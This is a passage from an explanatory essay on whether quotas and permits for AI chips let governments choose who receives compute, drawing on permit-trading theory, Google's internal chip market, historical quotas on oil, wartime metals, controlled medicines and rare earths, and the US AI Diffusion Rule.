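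Other parts of Plan A do let governments choose who receives chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would tell chip companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and that auditors would check that new chips went to data centres open to inspection. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal would also preserve some of the US lead over China in compute. Governments would thus negotiate how much compute each country gets and use licences to decide who may receive it. The auction would only divide a country's permits among customers who already had a licence.

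The four-buyer example shows how much the licence can matter. If the government refuses A a licence, the other three buyers want 750,000 chips in total, which is less than the quota, so all three, including the universities, get their full orders. But buyers no longer have to compete for permits, so the auction raises almost nothing. A government that was counting on $16 billion or more for a citizens' dividend would have a strong reason to grant A a licence.

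### Why the first owner usually doesn't matter

The example is a case of a general result about tradable permits. Suppose a company receives *e* permits for free and uses *x* chips, which are worth *V(x)* to it. Each chip costs *c* and each permit trades at *p*. The company's profit is

*V(x)* − *cx* − *p*(*x* − *e*), which equals *V(x)* − (*c* + *p*)*x* + *pe*.

The free permits appear only in the last term, *pe*, which is the same whatever *x* the company chooses. So the company buys chips until one more would be worth less than *c* + *p*, however many permits it started with. Using a free permit still costs the company *p*, because it could have sold the permit.

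Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argued that if people can bargain at no cost, a right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first. W. David Montgomery proved a version of this for pollution licences in 1972. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins called it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011), and found support for it in some real permit schemes but not all. They also explained that politicians like the property because a legislature can hand out permits to win over companies and regions, and the total pollution and the cost of reducing it should stay the same. Where the property holds, a government cannot use permits to choose recipients, because trading undoes its choices.

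The same result appears in a proposal for AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose free tradable allowances for running AI models, though not for training them. They want to cut energy use and help academics and smaller companies. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations a year loses 1/*x^k* from imperfect performance, where *k* is a positive constant. It pays *a* per operation in running costs, and allowances trade at *b* per operation. The company does best by performing

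*x\** = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

operations. Without the scheme, *b* drops out of the formula and *x\** is larger, so Bornstein and Bedi conclude that allowances reduce the use of compute. The size of the company's own allowance does not appear in the formula at all.

For example, if *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, in arbitrary units, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme and 5 with it. With an allowance for 10 operations, it sells the right to 5 of them, and with an allowance for only 2, it buys the right to 3 more, so it performs 5 either way. Under this model, a generous allowance would give a small company more money, which could keep it in business, but the company wouldn't use any more compute.

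### When the first owner does matter

The independence property assumes that trading costs are low. If finding a buyer or getting a transfer approved costs more than the trade is worth, the permits stay with whoever the government gave them to. In the four-buyer example, A values a permit $30,000 more than the cloud firm does and $45,000 more than the universities do, so ordinary brokers' fees would not stop these trades, but a slow official approval process might.

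The algebra also assumes that a company can raise money for any purchase that would pay off. An organisation with a fixed budget can't. If chips and permits cost $30,000 each, a university with $3 million can afford 50 chips when it has to buy its permits, but 100 when the government gives it the permits. So free permits can get chips to organisations that are short of money, but only if those organisations would rather use a permit to buy a chip than sell it at the market price. The universities in the four-buyer example sell their permits because a chip is worth only $35,000 to them, however much money they have.

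Market power is another exception. A company that holds most of the permits for sale can push up the price by selling fewer, and the permits it holds back stay with their first owner. This seems more likely in a market for AI chip permits than in a pollution market with thousands of power stations and factories, because a handful of companies buy most of the chips.

A company might also buy permits to stop a rival from using them. B's 300,000 permits are worth $40,000 each to B. If A would gain more than that from every chip B goes without, it could buy all 800,000 permits, use 500,000 and leave the rest idle. Blocking B would cost A at least $12 billion. If A held those permits from the start, it could block B by refusing to sell them. In theory this costs just as much, since A gives up the $12 billion it could have earned, but a company may find it easier to forgo that money than to raise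 it. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years, which would make this tactic cheaper because the idle allowances would keep some of their value. A government could discourage it by making unused permits expire.

Finally, the first allocation matters if a company can get more permits by changing its behaviour. This turns out to be important for Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal. Their theorem treats each company's allowance as fixed, but their formula for setting it is

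*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

*O* is the company's output, defined as the number of operations it performs, perhaps averaged over two years. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation. *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can set separately for each company. A company that performs more operations therefore gets a larger allowance.

If a company exactly meets the benchmark and has an assistance factor of 1, it uses up an allowance for one operation each time it performs an extra operation and, ignoring the delay from averaging, receives another. The allowance price therefore has no effect on it, and in the numerical example it goes back to performing 10 operations. If the regulator cuts its assistance factor to 0.5, the company gets back only half of the allowance it uses for each extra operation. Its total cost per operation is then 0.025, and it performs about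 6.3 operations.

The regulator can therefore influence who uses compute by adjusting *C*. Bornstein and Bedi suggest lowering it for companies that burn fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or behave like monopolists. But the number of allowances grows as companies perform more operations, so the regulator loses some control over the total, and the scheme works more like an efficiency standard than a quota.

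The money also probably would not reach the people Bornstein and Bedi want to help. Only companies above a certain level of compute would receive allowances, so most universities and young companies would have none to sell. The sellers would be the companies with allowances that use less power per operation than the benchmark. Bornstein and Bedi cite Google's report that it has cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, which suggests that some of the largest companies might be sellers.

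### Banning resale

The simplest way to preserve the first allocation is to forbid holders from selling their permits. In the four-buyer example, each buyer wants at least as many chips as it has permits, so A gets 50,000 chips, B 300,000, the cloud firm 400,000 and the universities 50,000. With resale banned, the government can choose any of the 16 possible groups of recipients. For example, it could supply only the cloud firm and the universities by issuing 450,000 permits between them and none to the developers, A and B. No quota could produce that result through price alone.

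Non-tradable permits let the government choose who receives the chips by preventing trades that both sides want. The buyers value their chips at $61 billion in total when they can trade permits and at $46.75 billion when they can't. The $14.25 billion difference is what the extra 450,000 chips would have been worth to A, minus what they are worth to the cloud firm and the universities.

The government also has to guess how many chips each recipient needs. If it gave the universities 80,000 permits, they would use 50,000, and the other 30,000 chips would not be made even though A would pay $80,000 for each. Officials could cancel and reissue unused permits, but then recipients would have a reason to buy chips they don't need in order to keep their allocation.

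Economists who study redistribution have reached a similar conclusion about resale. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey ways to share the gains if AI replaces most human work, including compute permits issued by the state. One policy they favour is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the income from capital such as data centres. They warn that this policy would no longer reduce inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their shares. A government that wants to spread compute widely has the same reason to restrict the transfer and accumulation of permits.

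A ban on selling permits would not stop the cloud firm from renting its 400,000 chips to A, or stop A from taking over a company that holds permits. The government would need separate rules for both.

### Purchasing power that is only good for chips

Google can choose who gets compute without giving each recipient a fixed number of chips. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes a market that Google runs among its own teams. The market covers several hundred thousand AI chips, which teams use mainly to train models, and has several thousand users a day.

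At Google, managers decide how much purchasing power each part of the company has, and prices then determine which chips each team gets. Senior administrators give each business unit a "market weight" that reflects its importance to the company. Each unit's administrators then distribute credits among its teams. If a unit has a weight of *W* and issues *C* credits in a given period, each credit is worth *W*/*C* in the wider market. A unit can't gain purchasing power by issuing more credits, because each one becomes worth less.

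Software bids on each team's behalf. About once a minute, the system finds the price for each type of chip at which demand does not exceed supply. A team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid can buy at that price, whichever is smaller.

This rule would avoid the waste in the resale example. Suppose the government gives the four buyers credits instead of permits, in the same amounts: 50,000 for A, 300,000 for B, 400,000 for the cloud firm and 50,000 for the universities. If everyone spends all their credits, the price is one credit per chip and the result is the same as with non-tradable permits. But if the universities need only 20,000 chips this year, the price falls to 0.625 credits. B and the cloud firm already have all the chips they want, so A gets the 30,000 chips the universities don't need, for a total of 80,000. The universities can save their remaining credits.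 A still can't use its wealth to get more chips, because the credits come only from the government.

Sivan and colleagues compared two groups of the same type of chip, each numbering in the hundreds of thousands. A market allocated one group, and managers had divided up the other in advance. On average, 93 per cent of the market's chips were in use, against 75 per cent of the other group's. Low-priority jobs that ran only because chips were free took up 5.67 per cent of the market's chips and 33.5 per cent of the other group's. The gap is large, although the comparison comes from the team that built the system and the two groups may have had different kinds of users.

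They say the gain arose because managers know which projects matter most to the company, while engineers know when and where a job needs chips. Under the old system, managers had to decide both, usually every three or six months. Officials would have the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree, because they know less about the companies they regulate than Google's managers know about their own teams. With credits, a government could set universities' purchasing power without working out which chips they need.

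Some of the old allocation survives, as it would under a quota on new chips. Business units have preferential access to chips they bought before the market existed, which reduces what their teams pay. If a unit owns 6,000 chips and buys the use of 4,000 more at 10 credits each, it pays 40,000 credits for 10,000 chips, so its teams pay only 4 credits per chip.

Google can do this because it owns the chips and its teams can't bring in money from outside. A government would have to stop companies from paying each other for credits, or the system would turn back into a market for tradable permits. The government would also have to justify its weights to companies that could take it to court, while Google's administrators only have to answer to their bosses.

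### Reserving a share for one group

A government that mainly wants to protect universities could let everyone else trade freely. It would sell 750,000 permits and set aside the other 50,000 for use only by universities. The universities would get 50,000 chips, A would get 500,000 and B would get 250,000.

The universities' chips all come from B's share, because B is the lowest bidder still buying. A reserved share lets the government choose who gains chips but not who loses them. To limit A, officials would have to reserve more than 300,000 permits, and by then B would have no chips. A ceiling on how many permits one company may hold would affect A first. With a ceiling of 300,000 and no reserved share, A and B would each get 300,000 chips and the cloud firm would get 200,000.

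A reserved permit is also only a right to buy a chip, so it doesn't help a university that can't afford one. With a reserve, other buyers would pay up to $70,000 for a chip and its permit, so the chipmaker would lose a lot of money by charging everyone a price the universities can afford. If it charged more, the reserved permits would go unused. The government could prevent this by capping the price of the reserved chips or giving the universities money to buy them.

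### Charging some buyers more permits per chip

A risk weight is the number of permits a buyer must hand over for each chip. If officials think buyer A is more dangerous than the others, they can make A hand over two permits per chip while the others hand over one, and everyone can still trade.

A would pay up to $50,000 above the chip's price for one more chip. With a weight of two, A needs two permits per chip, so it would pay at most $25,000 per permit. B would pay $40,000 and now outbids A. B takes 300,000 permits, and A uses the other 500,000 to get 250,000 chips. With a weight of three, A would pay only $16,667 per permit, which is less than the cloud firm's $20,000. B and the cloud firm then get all the chips they want, and A gets about 33,000.

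| Permits A needs per chip | Most A would pay per permit | A's chips | B's chips | Cloud firm's chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 1.2 | $41,667 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 550,000 |
| 3 | $16,667 | 33,333 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 733,333 |

The row for 1.2 shows that a small weight can take chips only from the safer company, B. A still outbids B, so it buys 600,000 permits to get the same 500,000 chips as before, and B loses 100,000 chips. A pays more, but in this example it starts to lose chips only when its weight is above 1.25. A regulator can't find that threshold without knowing what A and B would pay, and the threshold moves if the chipmaker changes its price. Weights also affect the total number of chips, which falls and then rises again in the table, so a government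 using weights to choose recipients would probably have to adjust the number of permits as well.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes a version of this idea. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on the compute they use and other signs of what the model might be able to do. It would cap the total compute for those runs and issue tradable permits measured in units of compute. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the regulator would use their findings to raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules.

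These permits apply to training runs, so they would not affect who buys chips for other purposes. Christoph also does not suggest that officials pick companies by name. A developer with a high weight could reduce it by improving its safeguards, and a small, careful developer could outbid a richer, careless one. This selects companies by their conduct, with the advantage that they know what they must do to get more compute.

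The incentive to spend on safety could be very strong. If the government auctions the permits in the four-buyer example and gives A a weight of two, A pays $80,000 per chip, including permits, which is the chip's full value to A. With a weight of one, A gets 500,000 chips at $50,000 to $70,000 each and gains between $5 billion and $15 billion. It would therefore be worth A spending up to that much on safety to lower its weight from two to one. A reduction from 1.2 to one would be worth less, and Christoph gives no figures for the multiplier, so it is hard to say how much difference his version would make.

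The Astral Codex Ten article *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a related idea in Plan A, which assigns weights to chips rather than buyers. If production of ordinary consumer chips roughly doubled from its current level, governments might limit how many of them companies could sell, but exempt any that designers had changed so that nobody could use them to train AI, in effect giving those chips a weight of zero. Anyone could buy the exempt chips, so governments would not have to judge the buyers.

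Judging developers is harder. Christoph acknowledges that they might split a large training run into pieces small enough to escape the rules, and compares the scheme to banking, where regulators require more capital for riskier assets and banks look for ways around the requirement. Evaluators would also face pressure, because a favorable report on A's safeguards could be worth billions of dollars to A, and an unfavorable one about as much to its competitors. They would therefore need a secure source of income that doesn't come from any of these companies.

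## What do quotas on other goods show?

No government has issued permits for AI chips, but governments have set quotas on oil, medicines and rare-earth metals, and in wartime the United States divided up its steel, copper and aluminium by quantity. Records from these programmes show who held the rights and who ended up with the goods. Officials sometimes chose the final users, but to do so they always needed contracts, licences or special exemptions in addition to the limit on the total.

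### Oil import tickets, 1959 to 1973

In March 1959 President Eisenhower limited US imports of crude oil and most oil products, arguing that cheap foreign oil threatened national security by weakening domestic producers. An earlier voluntary programme had failed. It had no penalties, and it covered only crude oil, so companies imported partly refined oil instead. Cicchetti and Gillen (1973), in *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program*, report that these imports rose by 6,700 per cent in a single year. According to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), the mandatory limit east of the Rocky Mountains was 9 per cent of demand at first, and later 12.2 per cent of domestic production. West of the Rockies, companies could import whatever domestic wells could not supply.

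The right to import a barrel was called a ticket. The government gave refiners free tickets based on how much oil they processed, on a sliding scale that favoured small firms. In 1969 a refiner east of the Rockies got tickets for 19.5 per cent of its first 10,000 barrels a day, 11 per cent of the next 20,000, 7 per cent of the next 70,000 and 3 per cent of anything above that. A refiner processing 10,000 barrels a day therefore got tickets for 1,950 barrels. One processing 200,000 got tickets for 12,050, or about 6 per cent of its oil.

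Many refiners were far inland and had little use for foreign oil because it cost so much to carry from the coast. They could not legally sell their tickets, but they could exchange them with a coastal refiner, which would take the foreign crude and supply domestic crude in return. According to one explanation cited by the Tariff Commission, this odd rule existed because officials did not want to admit in public that the tickets were worth money.

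Cicchetti and Gillen put the average 1970 price east of the Rockies at $3.93 a barrel for domestic crude and $2.50 for foreign, which made a ticket worth $1.43 a barrel. Suppose an inland refiner bought 1,000 barrels of foreign crude for $2,500 and exchanged them with a coastal refiner for 850 barrels of domestic crude, worth about $3,340. The inland refiner gained $840. The coastal refiner gave up that $3,340 of crude for oil that would have cost it $3,930 at the domestic price, so it gained $590. The exchange ratio determined how the two refiners split the ticket's value.

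The coastal refiners ended up with the foreign oil and the inland refiners got part of the saving, much as the theory of tradable permits predicts. Chemical companies that could not use crude oil also received tickets, and exchanged them for raw materials they could use. The ban on selling tickets changed how they were paid for but had little effect on where the oil went.

Most of the money at stake did not depend on who held the tickets. About 1.2 million barrels a day counted towards the limit east of the Rockies in 1970, so at $1.43 a barrel the tickets were worth at most about $640 million a year. Cicchetti and Gillen estimate that oil consumers there paid producers and refiners an extra $6.7 billion, because the shortage of imports raised the price of all oil. They attribute part of this to shipping rules and state limits on oil production. For the whole country, they put these extra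 payments at $7.4 billion and the waste at $3.5 billion. Half of the waste is the extra cost of producing oil at home instead of importing it. The other half, which they assumed to be equally large, is what consumers lost by buying less oil at the higher price.

Officials had much more say over recipients when they made exceptions. In the 1960s Phillips Petroleum agreed privately with the Department of the Interior to invest about $220 million in Puerto Rico, and got permission to import 50,000 barrels of crude oil a day into the island. Several other companies then got special allocations. A new refinery in Puerto Rico could not compete without a special allocation, so the government in effect decided who could enter the industry. In the Virgin Islands, the Secretary of the Interior chose Hess Oil over Coastal States Gas, and nobody published the reasons.

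The quota also exempted oil that arrived overland, since supplies from Canada and Mexico seemed secure. Tankers therefore carried Mexican oil to Brownsville, Texas, where trucks drove it across the border into Mexico and straight back, and another tanker then took it to the east coast. The government did not close this loophole until 1971. The tickets a factory earned also depended on how it was classified. A factory that turned 51 per cent of its inputs by weight into petrochemicals earned tickets on all its inputs, while one that turned 49 per cent did not qualify as a petrochemical plant.

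Presidents issued 24 proclamations to keep the programme working. *Memorandum From C. Fred Bergsten of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Henry Kissinger in January 1970, reported that most of a cabinet task force wanted to replace the quotas with a tariff, which might save consumers $5 billion a year and leave less room for lobbying. President Nixon kept the quotas until April 1973. By then foreign oil cost about as much as domestic oil, and the inland refiners' tickets had lost most of their value.

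Bohi and Russell find in *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy* that almost every dispute over the tickets went against the big companies that had originally imported the oil. Small refiners, inland refiners, chemical companies and island territories won favours, and consumers paid for them without noticing. They judge that the programme failed if its purpose was to buy energy security cheaply, but that it succeeded in surviving. A chip quota with free permits could well have similar results. The largest developers might lose some of the quota rent to better-organised or more sympathetic groups and still end up with most of the chips.

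### Steel, copper and aluminium in the Second World War

When the United States began to rearm, it tried to use priority ratings to direct scarce materials. Officials graded each contract by its importance to the war effort, starting at A-1, and manufacturers had to complete higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why this rating system broke down. Officials tended to give every contract the top rating, A-1, because they could be blamed if a contract with a lower rating ran late. Contractors could also rate their own orders to subcontractors, and they chose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later had to add more grades above those.

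A rating puts an order in a queue but doesn't limit how much its holder can take. If mills have 100 tons of steel and customers hold top-rated orders for 150 tons, the ratings can't settle who goes without. It also cost an official nothing to issue another A-1. (The Defense Production Act still lets the US government move orders up the queue.)

The War Production Board, which took charge in January 1942, next tried to set how much raw material each manufacturer could buy. Its Production Requirements Plan covered a long list of materials, and the board had too few staff to run it. Time magazine reported later that year that the plan had failed because of red tape.

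Its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, limited only steel, copper and aluminium. Government departments held the rights. Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy Department and the Office of Civilian Supply, told the board how much of each metal they needed. A committee compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required accounts that would stop any agency from overdrawing, so an agency that wanted more steel for one project had to take it from another project. By August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), fourteen claimant agencies were receiving allotments every quarter.

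An agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, and they passed parts of it to their subcontractors. Each order for metal carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket, and the mill had to honour it. But a company could pass on an allotment only to a supplier that needed the metal for an approved production schedule. A tank maker could give part of its allotment to the firm that made its gun mounts, but could not sell it to a toaster maker. Violators faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

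The metal therefore went to particular firms for particular purposes, whatever anyone else would have paid. Of the four programmes, this one gave the government the most control over recipients. The board divided the total among the agencies but did not choose most of the recipients itself, since the agencies knew their contractors and the contractors knew their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the plan as a retreat from detailed central planning, which had proved unworkable. Google's internal chip market divides these decisions in a similar way.

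Even with fixed totals, agencies always asked for more than the expected supply. For one quarter they requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. But unlike under the rating system, the committee could refuse part of a request, and the agency then had to cut its programme to fit.

The board announced the plan in November 1942 but did not make it compulsory until July 1943, apparently because it struggled to find experienced people who would move to Washington. Historians have still given the plan much of the credit for American war production, which rose from about $30 billion of munitions in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the United States was already starting to cut munitions production by the time the plan took effect. They add that the earlier delays in production may simply have been the time it takes to build factories. If they are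 right, the plan did little to increase output, but their argument gives little reason to doubt that it got steel to the recipients the government intended.

Allotting metal was easier because the government was buying most of the goods made from it. The Navy knew how many ships it had ordered and roughly how much steel each one needed, and it could see whether the ships arrived. A government that allotted chips to private AI developers would have no orders of its own to check against, and would have to rely on what the developers told it about their plans.

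### Controlled medicines and the stimulant shortage

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets yearly quotas for Schedule II medicines, which have accepted medical uses but a high potential for abuse. They include opioid painkillers and the stimulants used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as Adderall. For each substance, the DEA estimates how much the country will need and sets a national total. It then gives a manufacturing quota to each company that makes the active ingredient and a procurement quota to each company that buys the ingredient to make medicines.

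The DEA's quotas on controlled medicines apply only to manufacturers. Doctors decide which patients may have the medicine, and a patient with a prescription still has to find a pharmacy that has it in stock. If the DEA halved a quota, it would not be choosing which patients went without the medicine.

Manufacturers have no market in which to sell quota they don't need. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA, DEA asks stimulant makers to boost production or pass on allotments*, reports that the DEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to stimulant makers in August 2023, asking those with unused quota to make more or give up the excess so that other companies could use it. The agencies said that makers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70 per cent of their 2022 quota and could have supplied roughly a billion more doses.

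There can be a shortage even when the national quota is big enough. Suppose patients need 90 million doses of a drug and the DEA lets two companies make 50 million each. One has trouble at its factory and makes only 20 million. The other could make more but has to stop at 50 million. Patients get 70 million doses, 20 million fewer than they need, while 30 million doses of quota go unused. If companies could trade quota, the second could have bought what it needed from the first.

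It is hard to say how much the quotas contributed to the shortage that the FDA announced in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that at least one manufacturer had complained of trouble getting its quota adjusted but gave no details, and that companies generally keep such information to themselves. Citeline's *Relying On Perfection In An Imperfect World* points out that stimulants are profitable to make, so the shortage can't be put down to low profits, a usual cause, and that quotas make it hard for manufacturers to respond when supply changes.

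There is better evidence that the DEA was slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the quota process and shortages from 2001 to 2013. Drug Topics' *DEA needs better management of quota process for controlled substances* reports the GAO's finding that every year from 2001 to 2014, the DEA missed its 1 July deadline for answering companies' yearly applications. In 2011 it answered 182 days late on average, almost at the end of December. The DEA also had 30 days to answer requests for extra quota, and in 2011 and 2012 it met that deadline 21 per cent of the time.

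In a May 2024 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2024) cited GAO's work as showing that poor administration of the quotas had led to shortages. But GAO said it could not confirm whether late quotas had caused or worsened shortages, partly because the DEA's data were unreliable.

The DEA has maintained that the totals were high enough. In October 2025 it raised that year's quota for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient in Adderall, from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams. But the agency said the old quota already covered medical demand and the increase was for companies developing new products, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*. Late in 2026 it raised that year's quotas for amphetamine and methylphenidate to ease shortages, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas*. So the totals may have begun to limit supply by then, even if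 they did not in 2022.

Quotas probably made it harder for companies with working factories to end the stimulant shortage, though they probably did not start it. This would be only a guess if the unused quota were not so large.

The shortage has lasted a long time, and in February the FDA still listed key stimulants as short (Wosinska and Graham, Brookings 2026). In July the DEA was proposing to collect more data from manufacturers, including the start date and length of each production cycle. Wosinska and Graham replied in a second Brookings paper (2026) that this would probably make supply tighter, because better data would not change how the DEA turns estimates of need into quotas. Officials who hand out non-tradable chip permits would face the same difficulty in turning estimates of need into allocations.

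### China's rare-earth exports

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, phones and hybrid cars. In 2014 China had about a third of the world's deposits but more than 90 per cent of production, according to *WTO upholds 'rare earth' ruling against China* (2014). China limited its companies' exports to just over 30,000 tons a year, with further cuts in 2010, according to ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*.

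The Chinese government divided the quota among exporters. The law forbade them to buy or sell quota certificates, but they could sell the metal to any foreign customer. So the quota determined which companies could export, while foreign buyers competed for the metal on price.

The quota did, however, favour companies in China, which could buy rare earths that foreign companies could not, because it applied only at the border. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in March 2014 that the restrictions worked as "a kind of consumption assurance" for Chinese industry, as the law firm Wiley reports in *WTO Panel Releases Finding that China’s Rare Earths Export Restrictions Violate its*. A foreign manufacturer could get the same access by moving its factory to China. An export quota on AI chips would similarly favour domestic developers over foreign ones, but it would not let the exporting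 government choose among foreign developers.

China dropped its rare-earth quotas at the start of 2015 because it had lost a case at the WTO. The United States, the European Union and Japan had complained about the quotas, and China replied that it was protecting health, the environment and a limited natural resource. It lost, and lost again on appeal in August 2014. Four days later, according to JD Supra, its commerce ministry said it would comply. *China–Rare Earths* (Bond and Trachtman, 2016) describes the main issue as how far conservation can excuse a limit on exports. The WTO panel also ruled against how China administered and allocated its quotas, though Third World Network reports that it rejected a European complaint about a rule that companies applying for quota on another metal, molybdenum, must have a record of exporting. A government that limited chip exports would more likely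 plead national security, which trade law covers with a separate exception.

In April 2025 China began to require licences to export seven of the less common rare earths and magnets containing them. Exporters must now tell the ministry who will use the material and for what. The old quota fixed the tonnage but let exporters choose their foreign buyers. Officials have published no limit on tonnage under the licences, but they can refuse to supply a particular arms manufacturer. They can also cause shortages by processing applications slowly, either unintentionally or without admitting the intent. Several carmakers stopped production lines within weeks because they could not get magnets.

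### How far this applies to AI chips

| Programme | Who held the rights | What they could do with them | Who picked the final user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil tickets | Mostly refiners | Exchange them for domestic oil | Refiners, by exchange |
| Controlled Materials Plan | Government agencies | Pass them to contractors for approved work | Agencies and contractors |
| Medicine quotas | Manufacturers | Use them or give them up | Doctors, by prescription |
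| Rare-earth quotas | Chinese exporters | Sell the metal to any foreign buyer | Exporters, mostly on price |

These cases support Sastry and colleagues' claim that a quota on its own adds nothing to a government's power to select recipients. They also suggest that naming the holders of the rights is not enough, because the holder is often a middleman. Selection depended on whether a rule still applied to the good after the first holder passed it on. The Controlled Materials Plan had such a rule for every supplier down to the mill. Four programmes are a small sample, and the most selective of them operated in wartime, with frozen prices and a public that largely accepted rationing.

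Chips would be easier to ration than steel in one respect, because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, while the Controlled Materials Plan had to reach a great many mills and workshops. A government could adapt the plan's allotment number. A developer would give its number to Nvidia with an order, Nvidia would pass it on to TSMC, and TSMC would make no AI chip without one. Officials would then know each chip's intended recipient before it was made.

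The greater difficulty comes after the chips are delivered. A refinery uses a barrel of oil once and a patient swallows a pill once, so whoever controls the delivery controls most of the use. But a chip works for years, and its owner can rent it to one company this month and another the next without moving it. Inland refiners who could not sell their tickets had to swap actual crude to get value from them. A cloud firm could get round a ban on trading permits much more easily, by renting out its chips.

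Chips also go out of date. The cabinet task force on oil worked out the cost of storing a year's supply of foreign oil in tanks or salt domes as an alternative to import quotas. A government's reserve of chips would not stay useful for long, because newer designs would overtake them. Delay would also do more harm. A manufacturer that gets its amphetamine quota six months late can still make the same pills, but a developer that gets its chips six months late may be training on hardware that its rivals are replacing. Officials would also have to revise their definition of an AI chip far more often than officials revised the definition of fuel oil under the oil programme.

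A quota would slow this process somewhat, since companies keep old chips for longer when new ones are scarce, as they did in 2026. But obsolescence would also give a government some power that the oil programme lacked. A developer that wanted to stay at the frontier would need new chips every few years, and officials could refuse it if it had broken the terms of its last permit.

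## How do governments already choose who receives exported AI chips?

The United States already refuses AI chips to particular buyers without limiting how many chips companies may make. Under US export law, companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on each application. For some buyers, officials start from a "presumption of denial", meaning they normally refuse. For others, they judge each case on its merits.

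Since January 2025, US officials have also adopted or considered several numerical limits on these exports. Most of these limits affected how many chips a buyer could get once officials had agreed to supply it. Whether it could buy any at all depended mainly on the licensing policy.

### Country limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 18 close partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could import as many chips as they wanted. Officials would normally refuse exports to China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nearly all other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen, fell into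 a middle group, the only one with national limits.

The default limit was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit converts to the familiar figure of roughly 50,000 H100s. A country that bought the more powerful B200 would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same as chips improved, although CSIS describes the limit as shrinking. The country would have fallen behind because its competitors had no limit.

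Many purchases did not count towards the national limit. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence, as long as the exporter or buyer notified the bureau. If thirty universities in one country had each bought that many, together they would have had more chips than the national limit allowed.

Companies could also apply for "validated end user" status, which let them import chips without a licence for each order. CSIS calculates that this status would have let a company from the middle group install about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with the ceiling rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that each approved company would have its own allocation in the host country, separate from the national one. A single approved company could therefore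 eventually have had more than six times its country's default limit.

Suppose two companies in a middle-group country want chips. One wants 200,000 H100-equivalents and the other wants 60,000. If neither has approved status, they must share the national limit of about 50,000, and US officials decide how by granting or refusing licences. If officials give the larger company approved status, the national limit stays the same, but the larger company can have its full 200,000 by the end of 2026 and the smaller one can have the whole 50,000.

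Companies based in the United States or a partner country could get a broader approval, which let them build data centres across the middle group. A US company with this approval had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and three quarters in the United States and partner countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. A cloud firm with a million H100-equivalents could put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there. These proportional limits favoured the largest American cloud companies, but only because the rule first specified which companies could get the approval.

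The national limit still mattered because companies that could import freely would have had little reason to seek approval. Applicants from the middle group had to meet strict security standards, show that they were cutting supply-chain ties with China, and satisfy four US government departments. Governments also had an incentive to reach an agreement with the United States, which could double their country's limit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The best argument that a limit on quantity can add to a government's power to select may be that it makes the government's permission more valuable.

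The rule also selected recipients by nationality. Officials would by default deny exports to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an embargoed country, wherever it wanted to put the chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not have bought chips to use in Malaysia even if Malaysia had used none of its allocation.

CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, because developers there were planning about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, with ByteDance as a major tenant. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have taken the company over the 7 per cent limit. CSIS also warned that middle-group countries might jointly build an AI industry that depended less on the United States. But some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia would have found chips easier to get, because they had previously needed a licence for every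 purchase.

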